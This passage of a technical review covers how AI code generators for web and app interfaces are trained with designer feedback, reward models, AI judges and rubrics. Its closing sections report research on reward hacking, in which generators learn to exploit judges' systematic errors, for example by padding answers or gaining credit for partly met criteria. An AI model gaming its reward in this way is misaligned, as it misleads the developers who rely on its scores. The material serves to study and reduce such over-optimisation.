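2. UIClip scored the screenshot against the description of the page. The score rose if the screenshot resembled a well-designed version of that screen, and fell if it resembled a poorly designed version or an empty screen.
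3. The team adjusted UIClip until the screens that designers preferred tended to score higher than the rejected ones by a set margin. The adjusted model was the reward model.
4. The generator wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 descriptions, and the reward model scored all of them.
5. For each description, the team paired the page that scored highest with another page picked at random.
6. The team trained the generator on these pairs with an algorithm called ORPO. It teaches the generator to imitate the better page, and raises the odds of writing that page relative to the other one.

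Training in step 3 tries to reduce a number called the loss. For each pair, the loss is

loss = max(0, s_rejected − s_preferred + m)

Here s_preferred and s_rejected are the scores of the two screens, and m is the margin, which the team set at 0.01. Suppose the rejected checkout page scores 0.28. If the preferred page scores 0.27, the loss is 0.02, and training pushes the two scores in the right direction. If the preferred page scores 0.285, it is ahead but by less than the margin, so a loss of 0.005 remains. At 0.29 or above, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. (The first version of the paper prints the two scores the other way round, which would train the model to favour the rejected page.)

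Under the Bradley–Terry formula, by contrast, widening the gap between two scores always lowers the loss, however large the gap already is. Ignoring pairs whose scores are already far enough apart may help when there are only 64 edits or 181 sketches to learn from, but the gap then no longer gives the probability that a person prefers one page to the other.

The team adjusted UIClip only slightly, training just its last layer for 100 steps of 32 pairs each. About half of those 3,200 pairs were labelled automatically with UIClip's own scores. Designers had seen only the best eight of every 32 pages, so the team added these pairs, drawn from all 32, to give the reward model examples of poor pages. The other 1,600 or so were designers' pairs, and on average each sketch pair was used about nine times, each edit 25 times and each ranking only once or twice. Because about half of its training used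 UIClip's own scores as labels, the result is best understood as UIClip with a correction from designers.

In the GRPO loop, the generator keeps writing new pages and receiving new scores. Apple's team instead scored every page before training the generator, and went through the pairs once. This is simpler, takes less compute, and gives the generator less opportunity to learn to produce pages that the reward model overrates. But the reward model never scored the improved generator's pages, so training could not correct any new faults in them.

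### Sketches helped most and rankings did not help

Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of the four forms of feedback. They compared these generators with the original Qwen2.5-Coder and with a version trained on UIClip's scores alone. Six members of the research team looked at pairs of screenshots made from the same description and picked the better design, without knowing which generator had made which. They made 405 comparisons.

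Training with UIClip alone improved the generator. Obvious faults such as overlapping text decided some comparisons, and UIClip had learned about such faults from damaged pages. Training on designers' sketches produced the best generator, and training on their edits produced the second best. Comments and rankings led to no change or a slight decline, and the generator trained on rankings was the worst even though it had by far the most designer data.

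Each generator took part in about 135 comparisons, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 8 points. The lead of sketches over edits and the declines for comments and rankings were not statistically significant. There is solid evidence that sketches and edits helped and that rankings did not, even though there were six times as many rankings.

The research team's low agreement with the rankings could explain this, but members of that team also judged the finished generators. If their taste differed from that of Apple's designers, they would have disagreed with the designers' rankings and also disliked pages from a generator trained on those rankings. The designers might have rated that generator higher. It is also unclear whether people outside the research team would see an improvement from sketches.

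The team then used the sketch-trained reward model to train two more generators, a small Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters and the newer Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. A second round of blind comparisons showed that the reward model had significantly improved every generator the team tried. The trained Qwen3-Coder came first and significantly outperformed GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model.

GPT-5 was at some disadvantage. The trained Qwen3-Coder had practised on thousands of descriptions in the test's exact format, with the same instructions about which code libraries to use and the same request for something like an "award-winning iOS app", whereas GPT-5 had only the instructions. Part of the gap may therefore come from practice with the format rather than from better design in general.

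All three generators also belong to the Qwen family, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may therefore overstate how widely the method works. Designers marked up the faults of one Qwen model, and related models may share many of those faults. A generator that makes different mistakes might benefit less.

In the same test, Qwen3-Coder without any design training beat the sketch-trained Qwen2.5-Coder, which is about the same size. One generation of general improvement, including roughly twice as much training data, helped more than the designers' feedback. The feedback also improved the newer model, but a developer would need to check whether it would improve a current one.

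The 181 annotations adjusted a model that had already learned from 2.3 million screenshots, so the result doesn't show that 181 annotations are enough to teach a model design. Developers of image generators have far more votes to work with. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 5 million pairs from a public arena, after filtering out careless voters. It is built on a model with 27 billion parameters, about 180 times as many as UIClip. None of the studies here describes a comparable reward model for interfaces, and even the largest web-design arenas had collected only hundreds of thousands of votes by mid-2026.

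### One designer's taste or everyone's

Apple's reward models combined the opinions of all 21 designers. Peng and colleagues tested whether a judge model predicts a designer's choices better if it learns from that designer alone. They also started with a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human ratings. For each of the 20 designers in *DesignPref*, they trained a personal judge on 360 of that designer's choices and tested it on 120 others. They also trained a pooled judge on all 20 designers' training choices, 7,200 in total, and tested it on the same test pairs.

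The loss required a larger margin when a designer had called the preferred screen "much better". The table gives the share of choices that each judge predicted correctly, averaged over the designers.

| Judge | Designers' choices used in training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| UIClip, unchanged | None | 55.1% |
| Pooled judge, small sample | 360, drawn from all designers | 56.7% |
| Personal judge, ignoring strength of preference | 360, from one designer | 57.2% |
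| Pooled judge | 7,200, from all designers | 57.5% |
| GPT-5, without examples | None | 57.7% |
| Personal judge | 360, from one designer | 60.2% |

The personal judges beat the pooled judge by 2.7 points, or about three more correct answers out of 120 for each designer, although each personal judge was trained on a twentieth of the data. This is less surprising than the 20-to-1 ratio suggests, because all the designers judged the same 360 pairs of screens. The pooled judge was trained on 20 opinions of each pair, but on no more designs than a personal judge. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a small personal dataset would beat a large one that covered thousands of different screens.

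The personal judges did better than the pooled judge only when they used strength of preference. One explanation is that the designers used "much better" very differently, so the larger margin had a consistent meaning within one designer's labels but not across a mixture of 20. The pooled judge might have done better if it had ignored strength, but Peng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

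When the judges had to predict the strength of a preference as well as its direction, the pooled judge was right 41% of the time and the personal judges 34%. The pooled judge's score probably doesn't show that it could predict strength. About three-quarters of all choices were mild, so a judge with the same accuracy on direction could score about 43% by calling every preference mild.

None of these judges came close to the limit set by disagreement among designers. By the earlier estimate, a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single designer's choices about 70% of the time, and guessing would match 50%. The pooled judge closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing and that limit, and the personal judges closed about half.

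The later paper by Peng and colleagues suggests that the pooled judge fell short mainly because of how it learned. For each new pair of screens, their improved method finds the 100 most similar pairs in the collection and averages what other designers chose. Without using any of the designer's own choices, it reaches 61.1% accuracy, slightly better than the personal judges. The two papers' test conditions are not identical (the unchanged UIClip scored 56.5% in the later one), so a one-point difference means little. But the result undermines the earlier conclusion that pooling designers' opinions is worse, because it suggests that pooled choices can be at least as useful as personal ones if the method averages out the noise well.

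How much further personal judges could improve depends on how consistently designers choose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a rough guide, though it covers chatbot answers rather than designs. Ten people repeated some of their choices three days later without seeing what they had chosen before. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, rising to 74% when their first preference had been strong and falling to 59% when it had been slight.

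Under the simple model used earlier for agreement between designers, 68% consistency implies that a perfect judge of one person's taste would match about 80% of their choices. This estimate is rough, because the 68% figure comes from 75 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 11 points, and because choosing between screens may be easier or harder than choosing between answers. If designers are about as consistent as these people, a personal judge that is right 60% of the time has a lot of room to improve.

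More labels from each person may not be enough to achieve this. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict individuals' opinions about pieces of text. The models were more accurate for people who tended to agree with others, but not significantly more accurate for people who had provided more labels. The evidence is correlational and does not concern design, but it suggests that a designer with unusual taste, who has the most to gain from a personal judge, may get the least accurate one.

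### What a screenshot cannot show

UIClip loses much of a page's detail because it shrinks each screenshot until the shorter side is 224 pixels. It then moves a square window along the longer side and averages the results. Text that is 16 pixels high on a desktop screenshot with a height of 900 pixels shrinks to about 4 pixels, which is too small to read. On a phone screenshot 390 pixels wide, the same text shrinks to about 9 pixels. On a desktop checkout page, UIClip can detect a red message beside the card number but cannot assess whether the wording is helpful. Averaging the windows also loses information about how distant parts of a page relate, such as a total at the top and a pay button at the bottom.

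A reward model that accepts larger images would solve the problem of small text, but a screenshot would still show only one state of the page. UIClip's developers left error prevention and user control out of the design principles they trained it on, because a single screenshot cannot show either. A screenshot also omits the labels that a screen reader would read aloud, although a program can check for them in the code.

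Apple's experiment could not reveal these gaps. Its instructions to the generators forbade JavaScript, the language that controls most of what happens when someone uses a web page, and the human judges saw only screenshots of the first screen. The final test therefore missed the same problems as the reward. A checkout page with a pay button that did nothing would not have lost points at any stage.

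Wu and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could use an AI agent to explore a running app. *WebUIProof* (2026) describes a training method that does something similar. Its reward is a weighted sum of a score for screenshots, the share of interaction tests that an agent passes, and a bonus or penalty for common faults in the code. The paper reports that no single signal was sufficient and that the combination gave the most balanced improvement. Jiang and colleagues varied the weights in their own reward and similarly concluded that relying on looks alone may put too few constraints on how a site works.

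With the combined reward in *WebUIProof*, the share of builds that failed fell from about 56% to 36%. When an agent tried tasks on the sites, the share that worked, counting partial successes as half, rose from 26% to 42%. Most of that improvement came from more sites building successfully. Among sites that did build, the score rose only from about 60% to 65%, so adding interaction tests to the reward has not yet made it easy to train a generator to build working sites.

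## Using general-purpose AI models and written criteria as judges

Training a reward model requires preference pairs, and pairs from designers are scarce. The alternative is to ask a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT or Claude, to judge a page. Such a model needs instructions instead of training data, and unlike UIClip, it can read small text and the page's code. The developer still has to choose whether the model sees one page or two, how the pages are presented, whether it can click on them, and whether it gives an overall verdict or works through written criteria.

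### One page or two

*WebDevJudge* tested most of these choices on the same material. Li and colleagues gave AI judges 654 pairs of websites. For each pair, human annotators had already picked the better site or called a tie. GPT-4.1 did best at comparing pairs, so the table uses its results where possible.

| Who judged, and how | Verdicts that matched the label |
|---|---|
| People comparing two sites | 84.6% |
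| GPT-4.1 comparing two sites, from code and a screenshot | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 comparing two sites, from code alone | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 comparing two sites, from a screenshot alone | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 marking each site separately, on five-point scales | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 marking each site separately, against a yes-or-no rubric | 65.0% |
| An agent clicking through each site separately, with a rubric | 60.6% |

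A judge that always chose the second site would have scored 42%. Claude 4 Sonnet almost matched GPT-4.1 at comparing pairs, and the other large models scored between 66% and 69%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so 70% probably understates what current models can do.

Every model was more accurate when it compared two sites than when it scored each one separately, by over 8 points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that models, like people, have trouble using a scale consistently. Many training systems still score pages separately because GRPO needs a score for each one. GPT-4o, whose ratings of screenshots supplied most of the reward in *WebGen-R1*, matched only 53% of the labels when it scored each site on its own, using a screenshot.

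Comparing every pair among 16 checkout pages in both orders would take 240 comparisons, and the order does matter. When GPT-4.1 gave direct verdicts on pairs of sites and was then shown the same pairs in reverse order, about 17% of its verdicts changed, nearly always in favour of whichever site came second. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of comparisons by picking one attempt at random as an anchor and comparing the others with it. For 16 pages, that means 15 comparisons, or 30 in both orders. But if the anchor is the worst page, the other 15 all beat it, and they can be ranked only by how much they win by.

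Ties explain part of the gap between people and models. Of the 654 pairs, 109 were ties, but the AI judges compared total scores, which are rarely exactly equal. If GPT-4.1 never called a tie, it must have been right on about 84% of the untied pairs. That would still be below the 95.5% agreement that annotators with rubrics reached on untied pairs.

The annotators put working features ahead of looks, so a judge can do well on these labels without much sense of design and could do badly despite having good taste.

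### Code, screenshots and video

GPT-4.1 lost less than a point without the screenshot and nearly ten points without the code. Four other models showed the same pattern, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than four points without the code. This must be partly because the labels emphasized features, and a single screenshot of the first screen shows few of them. If the labels had been about appearance, screenshots might have mattered more than code.

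Video can show what a page does as well as how it looks. In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked models to rebuild 175 web pages from screen recordings, then recorded the rebuilt pages while a program scrolled through and hovered over them. On a sample of 50, five interface experts compared pairs of rebuilt pages and chose the one closer to the original. Three newer models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, also judged the pages. The table shows how often, on average, they agreed with the experts.

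| What the judge saw | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Video | 66.7% | 79.3% |
| Code and video | 64.0% | 86.7% |

When the judges had a rubric, giving them video as well as code raised agreement by an average of 10 percentage points. The gain was 18 points for Kimi K2.5, 10 for Qwen3.5 and only 2 for Gemini, which is one pair out of 50. The paper's headline figure of 96% (48 of 50 pairs) is Kimi K2.5's result with code, video and a rubric.

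Some of the benefit of recordings comes from catching obvious failures. Dai and colleagues found that a judge given only the code may give high marks to a page that comes up blank. The study did not test screenshots, which would also catch a blank page, so it is unclear how much the motion itself contributed. The recordings covered only scrolling and hovering. On a checkout page, they would show whether the pay button changes colour under the cursor but not whether payment works.

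The rubric made a bigger difference than the video, adding nearly 23 points when judges had both code and video. This task suits rubrics unusually well because there is an original to copy, and a rubric can list exactly what the copy should contain. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the judges received the original recording. If they did not, a judge without a rubric had no information about what the page was supposed to look like. A rubric may help less when a judge is choosing between two new checkout pages, because there is no original to check them against.

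### Looking or clicking

*WebDevJudge* tested a judge that could click through sites. A planner listed things to test, an agent called UI-TARS-1.5 tried them in a browser, and a third step turned the results into a verdict. Clicking should be an advantage on interactive sites, but this judge scored about 61%, about 4 points below GPT-4.1, which read single sites and marked them against a rubric. The 70% for comparing pairs is a less fair comparison because the agent tested each site separately.

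Li and colleagues trace the judges' mistakes to two main causes. One is that models often failed to recognise that two features do the same job. For example, one requirement asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the site had a row labelled "Presentation". The instructions allowed different wording, and a person accepted it, but both the language model and the agent marked the requirement as unmet.

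The judges also had trouble telling whether a feature works. Li and colleagues tested this separately with 502 small tasks. GPT-4.1, reading the code, recognised 90% of the working features, but 28% of the features it passed were broken. The agent recognised only 70% of the working features, because it sometimes failed to operate them, and 18% of the features it passed were broken. Both had an overall accuracy of about 75%. On a checkout page, a model reading the code might miss a pay button that sends the order to the wrong address, while an agent might get stuck on the expiry date and report that payment doesn't work.

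Combining the two methods raised agreement by just over a point. The team counted an interactive feature as working if either judge passed it, which is an odd rule because reading code already lets too many broken features through. UI-TARS-1.5 is now an old agent, and a better one would directly reduce the second kind of error.

### ReLook: training a generator on a vision model's scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, used a vision model as the critic while training two small generators, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The critic, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the request, the code and three screenshots, taken when the page loads and then one and two seconds later. It gives a single score that covers fit with the request, layout, typography, colour and interaction. The reward is

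reward = visual score × length factor

The length factor is 1 for outputs below 12,000 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 14,000, which discourages repetition. A 13,000-token checkout page with a visual score of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If any of the three screenshots is invalid because the page crashed or took too long, the reward is 0.

The generator can also request written feedback from the critic and revise the page. Some revisions made the page worse, so the team first penalized those, but the generator then learned to request feedback less often. The team replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far, and allows up to ten tries.

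The Qwen generator's average score on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, a collection of small web-building tasks, rose from 21.6 to 27.9 out of 100. The visual reward added 3.3 points, giving failed pages a zero added 1.0, and the rule about revisions added 2.0. Without the critic's help at test time, the trained generator scored 25.4. GPT-4o scored 33.3 on the same tasks.

During training, the share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to 80%. A page with no valid screenshot scores zero in the test as well, so some of the improvement probably comes from fewer pages failing to render.

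Effects on function were smaller and less consistent. The Qwen generator's pages passed 67.5% of unit tests, up from 65%. Training on visual scores without the feedback loop lowered that rate to about 63%, although the same training improved the Llama generator.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model from the critic, gave the ArtifactsBench scores, which makes it less likely that the generator merely learned one judge's quirks. But both the critic and Gemini did poorly when judging single sites in *WebDevJudge*, each matching about 50% of the labels. The *ReLook* paper relies on an earlier finding that both models agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time on ArtifactsBench tasks. The two studies used different tasks and labels, and it is hard to tell which figure applies better to the scores used in training.

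Five human annotators also ran pages that the trained and original Qwen generators made for 100 tasks, without knowing which generator had made each page. By majority vote, the trained generator was better on 50 tasks, worse on 20 and about the same on 30. That difference is far too large to be chance, though the paper says elsewhere that no additional human studies were conducted. If many of the original generator's pages failed to render, the trained generator won some tasks because its pages worked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that training helped, but weaker evidence that the generator got better at design.

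In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, tried a simpler method. Claude 4.5 Sonnet criticised a picture of each page, and the generator revised its code up to three times. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter generator to imitate the best version of each page, which raised its average score from 5.24 to 5.47 out of 10. Running the full critique-and-revision loop and keeping the best version gave 6.17, but the third revision alone averaged only 5.69. The same AI judge chose the best versions and scored the results, so part of that difference may be luck. Revising without criticism gained only 0.08 points, which suggests that the critic's comments helped.

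### Marking a page against a rubric

Asking a judge for several separate scores can make it more accurate. Sansford and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs from WebDev Arena that had a clear human winner. When the judge gave each page one overall score from 1 to 10, it agreed with the human vote on 48.5% of pairs, disagreed on 23% and gave equal scores on the rest. The team also tried averaging four scores: one for looks, one for code quality, and two for how well the visible page and the code met the request. Agreement rose to 69.5%, disagreement was 22%, and there were 40 fewer ties. Guessing the winners of those 40 pairs would have raised disagreement by about 10 points, so the separate scores must have contained useful information.

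A rubric goes further by listing criteria for a particular request. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the page meets:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here c is 1 if the page meets a criterion and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of that criterion. The table shows how two checkout pages score on a five-item rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Page A | Page B |
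|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase with a test card reaches the confirmation screen | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The total, including delivery, appears beside the pay button | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A message about a declined card explains what to do next | 2 | No | Yes |
| All text meets the contrast standard | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| No paid extras are ticked in advance | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 10 | **0.8** | **1.0** |

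Page A is tidy and calm. Page B has four typefaces, uneven gaps and a lime-green background, but no item on the list covers any of these, so it gets full marks. Training on these scores would make the generator more likely to produce pages like B.

The developer could add an item saying that the page should look polished. With a weight of 2, both pages would score 10 out of 12. With a weight of 3, page A would score 11 out of 13 and page B would score 10. Someone has to decide how much polish is worth compared with a helpful error message, and the judge still has the original difficulty of deciding what counts as polished.

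Criteria can also have more than two grades. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Their judge scores each of four criteria 0, 1 or 2. The finer scale makes ties less common within a group of attempts at the same request, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. Scores differed in 6.5% of groups with a pass-or-fail reward, and in 44% when the team combined the rubric with a graded measure of search results.

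Rubrics with yes-or-no items become less useful as the generator improves. If each of 16 attempts at a checkout page has a 90% chance of full marks, all 16 will get them about 19% of the time. At 99%, this happens about 85% of the time, so most of the training teaches the generator nothing, even if some pages are much more attractive than others.

### From fixed rubrics to learned ones

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, used weighted rubrics as a training reward for tasks without a checkable answer. A strong model writes the criteria in advance, and a judge marks each answer against them. According to Bansal and colleagues, such rubrics work better as a reward than a single overall score from an AI judge.

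The quality of the rubric matters a great deal, though. Chen and colleagues describe RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult comparisons. Replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy on it by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics tended to emphasise surface features such as format and length. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

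One remedy is to train the model that writes the rubrics on people's choices. Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, consists of two models with 8 billion parameters each. One reads a request and writes a rubric. The other reads the rubric and two answers, and picks the better answer. After some practice on examples, the models take turns to learn:

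1. The rubric writer stays fixed, and the judge earns a reward when it picks the answer that people preferred.
2. The judge stays fixed, and the rubric writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right answer.

Rubric-ARM doesn't need people to write or rate rubrics, because it treats a rubric as good if it helps the judge predict people's choices. Across ten tests of judging text, it averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for an earlier method that trained the rubric writer and judge separately, and 58.9% for the same kind of model without training. It scored only 63.2% on predicting preferences between pieces of creative and other writing, a task closer to judging design.

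Jia and colleagues leave the judge untrained and write new criteria for each comparison. The judge first lists the differences between two answers, then turns them into weighted criteria and gives each a mark from −2 to 2. Suppose that checkout page A shows the total far more clearly than page B, but B has slightly better spacing. If clarity has a weight of 3 and spacing a weight of 2, page A's score against B is

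(3 × 2 + 2 × (−1)) / (3 + 2) = 0.8

People's choices shape the judge indirectly, through a written guideline that tells it how to choose criteria. The team improved this guideline by trying edits and keeping those that made the judge agree more often with people on about 2,000 pairs. On RewardBench v2, a test of judging text, the full method scored 90.7%. The score fell to 86.2% when the judge wrote the criteria before seeing the answers, and to 86.1% when it marked each answer separately.

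Jia and colleagues also used the method to train a text generator, but the method's better judgement of pairs led to only a modest improvement in the trained model. The generator averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 for one trained with an ordinary reward model. Most of the difference came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, and the average gain on the other four was about one point.

Both teams worked with text, and Rubric-ARM could be harder to apply to interfaces. About 30% of individual designers' choices go against the majority, according to the earlier estimate. The rubric writer would often get no reward for a sensible rubric or get one for a bad rubric, so it would need more data or several votes on each pair.

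### Whether taste divides into items

The best argument for rubrics is that they require little expert time and leave a record people can inspect. Bansal and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten queries and explain their grades, condensed the explanations into four criteria, and checked the judge against experts' labels before using it in training with 79,000 examples. A design team could do the same for checkout pages in a few days. When a page loses marks, the team can see which criterion was responsible. If that criterion is wrong, they can rewrite it the same day, whereas correcting the same mistake in a reward model might require a new round of labels.

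Rubrics also help when models score pages one at a time, which is how most generators are scored. In *WebDevJudge*, replacing five-point scales with yes-or-no items raised agreement with the annotators' labels by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 6 for DeepSeek-V3. Part of that gain must come from the annotators having used the same rubrics to produce the labels. When the models compared two sites, direct verdicts were about as accurate as those based on criteria.

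The main objection to written criteria is that people may judge a design as a whole. A colour scheme and a typeface can each be good and still look wrong together, and no list of criteria can cover every combination. Chen and colleagues describe evidence from JudgmentBench, a study of expert legal work. Rankings based on rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, while rankings based on comparing whole pieces of work reached 0.91. Legal work differs greatly from visual design, but both depend on expert judgement that is hard to put into words.

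They also cite a proof, in the paper CARMO, that any fixed list of criteria will fail completely for some conceivable standard of quality. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a list that can't suit every possible standard may still approximate a particular shop's standard for checkout pages quite well.

Experts may agree on criteria that have little to do with results. For example, designers could all agree that a checkout page meets every criterion in a rubric and still be wrong about whether it helps customers. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with the share of customers who bought something. Some criteria predicted sales well and others hardly at all, and including the weak predictors made the total score less informative.

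Even if a generator doesn't learn to exploit them, rubrics are better at identifying bad pages than at choosing between good ones. A developer could use a rubric to reject checkout pages that cannot take a payment or that add unwanted extras, then ask a judge to compare the remaining pages directly. Another option Chen and colleagues discuss is to count errors instead of merits, because good answers to an open-ended request vary widely while mistakes are easier to list. A developer could use an error list to mark page B down for its four typefaces and uneven gaps, but the list would not help to choose between two pages with no obvious faults.

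## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against an automated judge

An automated judge can pass a test on ordinary pages and still be unsafe to train against, because training changes the pages it has to score. The generator learns to make more of whatever scores highly, including the kinds of pages the judge overrates. Eventually the score may keep rising while the quality people see stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking in many papers.

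### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a judge ranks checkout pages well but overrates any page with a marble texture behind the form, and 1 in 1,000 of the generator's pages has one. A test on 500 pairs would include about one such page, so the fault would barely affect the judge's measured accuracy. Training on 10,000 requests with 16 attempts each would produce about 160 such pages even if the generator never changed. Because these pages get unusually high scores, the generator learns to make more of them, and the judge's mistake affects more and more of the training.

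Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that a judge's errors merely add noise when it marks a fixed set of answers, but a systematic error during training gives the model an incentive to exploit it. Random errors do less harm because they favour no particular kind of page and mostly cancel out.

GRPO can amplify a small systematic error because it divides by the spread of scores in each group. If 15 checkout pages score 3.00 and one scores 3.01, that page's adjusted score is about +3.9, the same as if it had scored 5. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this amplification among the causes of over-optimisation in image generators. Another is that the generator keeps changing while the judge stays the same.

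Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the typical curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As the researchers optimised text against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of many outputs, the large model's score roughly followed

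gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from what the starting model usually writes, α reflects how helpful the judge is at first, and β reflects how quickly its mistakes erode the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a slightly different formula.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

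Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this process criterion by criterion in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge model marked as met. In each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading AI models marked the same answers, but its marks were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both.

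Every 25 steps, the team measured how much of the credit the model had newly won on individual criteria was rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because credit counted as wrong only if the panel was unanimous.

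The panel's scores also rose at first, then levelled off. Once there were few real improvements left to make, errors made up more of the new credit, so their growing share doesn't mean that the model was mostly getting worse. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its published scores give 19%). Training with the weak judge was still better than no training, but the last 250 steps did harm. The judge's own score didn't show this, because it was still at or near its peak at the end.

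Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to help sort 53,447 wrong credits into three main kinds. The examples in the table apply each kind to a checkout page.

| Judging error | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | What the judge accepts by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | The message about a declined card explains the problem and what to do next | A message that only says the card was declined |
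| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | The page states the total including delivery | Separate prices for goods and delivery, which the customer has to add up |
| Something related counts as the thing itself | 29.4% | Customers can pay without an account | A button for signing in with an account from another site |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions, so a better judge should make fewer errors of much the same kinds. Splitting each criterion into single requirements might reduce the first kind. For facts such as the total, Yu and colleagues use a method in which a language model extracts the value and a program checks it. The language model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reading what is there.

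*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges need to see any evidence before giving credit. GPT-5.5 deleted the content that the criterion required from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, they gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time. Deleting the required content therefore lowered these rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. GPT-5.5 may have left hints of the required content in some answers, but probably not in most.

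If the judge gives a page points it didn't earn, it can reverse what the generator learns from that page. Suppose four checkout pages score 2, 2, 3 and 3, which gives adjusted scores of −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the last page didn't deserve 2 of its points, its true score is 1, and the adjusted scores should have been 0, 0, +1.4 and −1.4. Training would make the generator more likely to produce the worst page in the group, instead of less likely.

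### When the judge is accurate but the rubric is incomplete

Even with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model got worse in ways that the rubric didn't cover. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric.

After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant, and they grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and only 9% was for things it should avoid. The share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid.

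The 78.4% may exaggerate the problem, because the judges without the rubric were told to score concision, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions penalise what the rubric encouraged. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. The untrained model won about 57% of the HealthBench questions on which both kinds of comparison had a clear winner. No people compared the answers, so it is unclear which verdict patients or doctors would have agreed with.

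Checkout pages can have the same problem. A rubric might ask for a delivery estimate, a returns policy, a security badge and a phone number. A generator can earn credit by adding all of them, and then try for more by adding other things the judge might count. Each addition makes the page more crowded, but the rubric has no criterion for crowding. The five-item rubric in the previous section gives only one of its ten points for leaving something out.

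Changing the rubric during training may help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write stories, using a frozen copy of the same model to compare attempts in pairs. The rubric began with one criterion and gained another every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. The model was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached a win rate of about 75% against its untrained version, as judged by GPT-5.2. A model trained on a fixed rubric levelled off at 55% to 65%. People preferred the changing-rubric model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This is solid evidence that long training against an imperfect judge can work, but it is less clear how much the changing rubric contributed, because the fixed-rubric model was also trained differently, on absolute scores rather than comparisons.

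### Repairing the judge with fresh feedback

Developers can also repair the judge during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. Each judge was another copy of the model in training. A version of Claude Opus acted as the expert, writing detailed critiques and giving scores out of 100.

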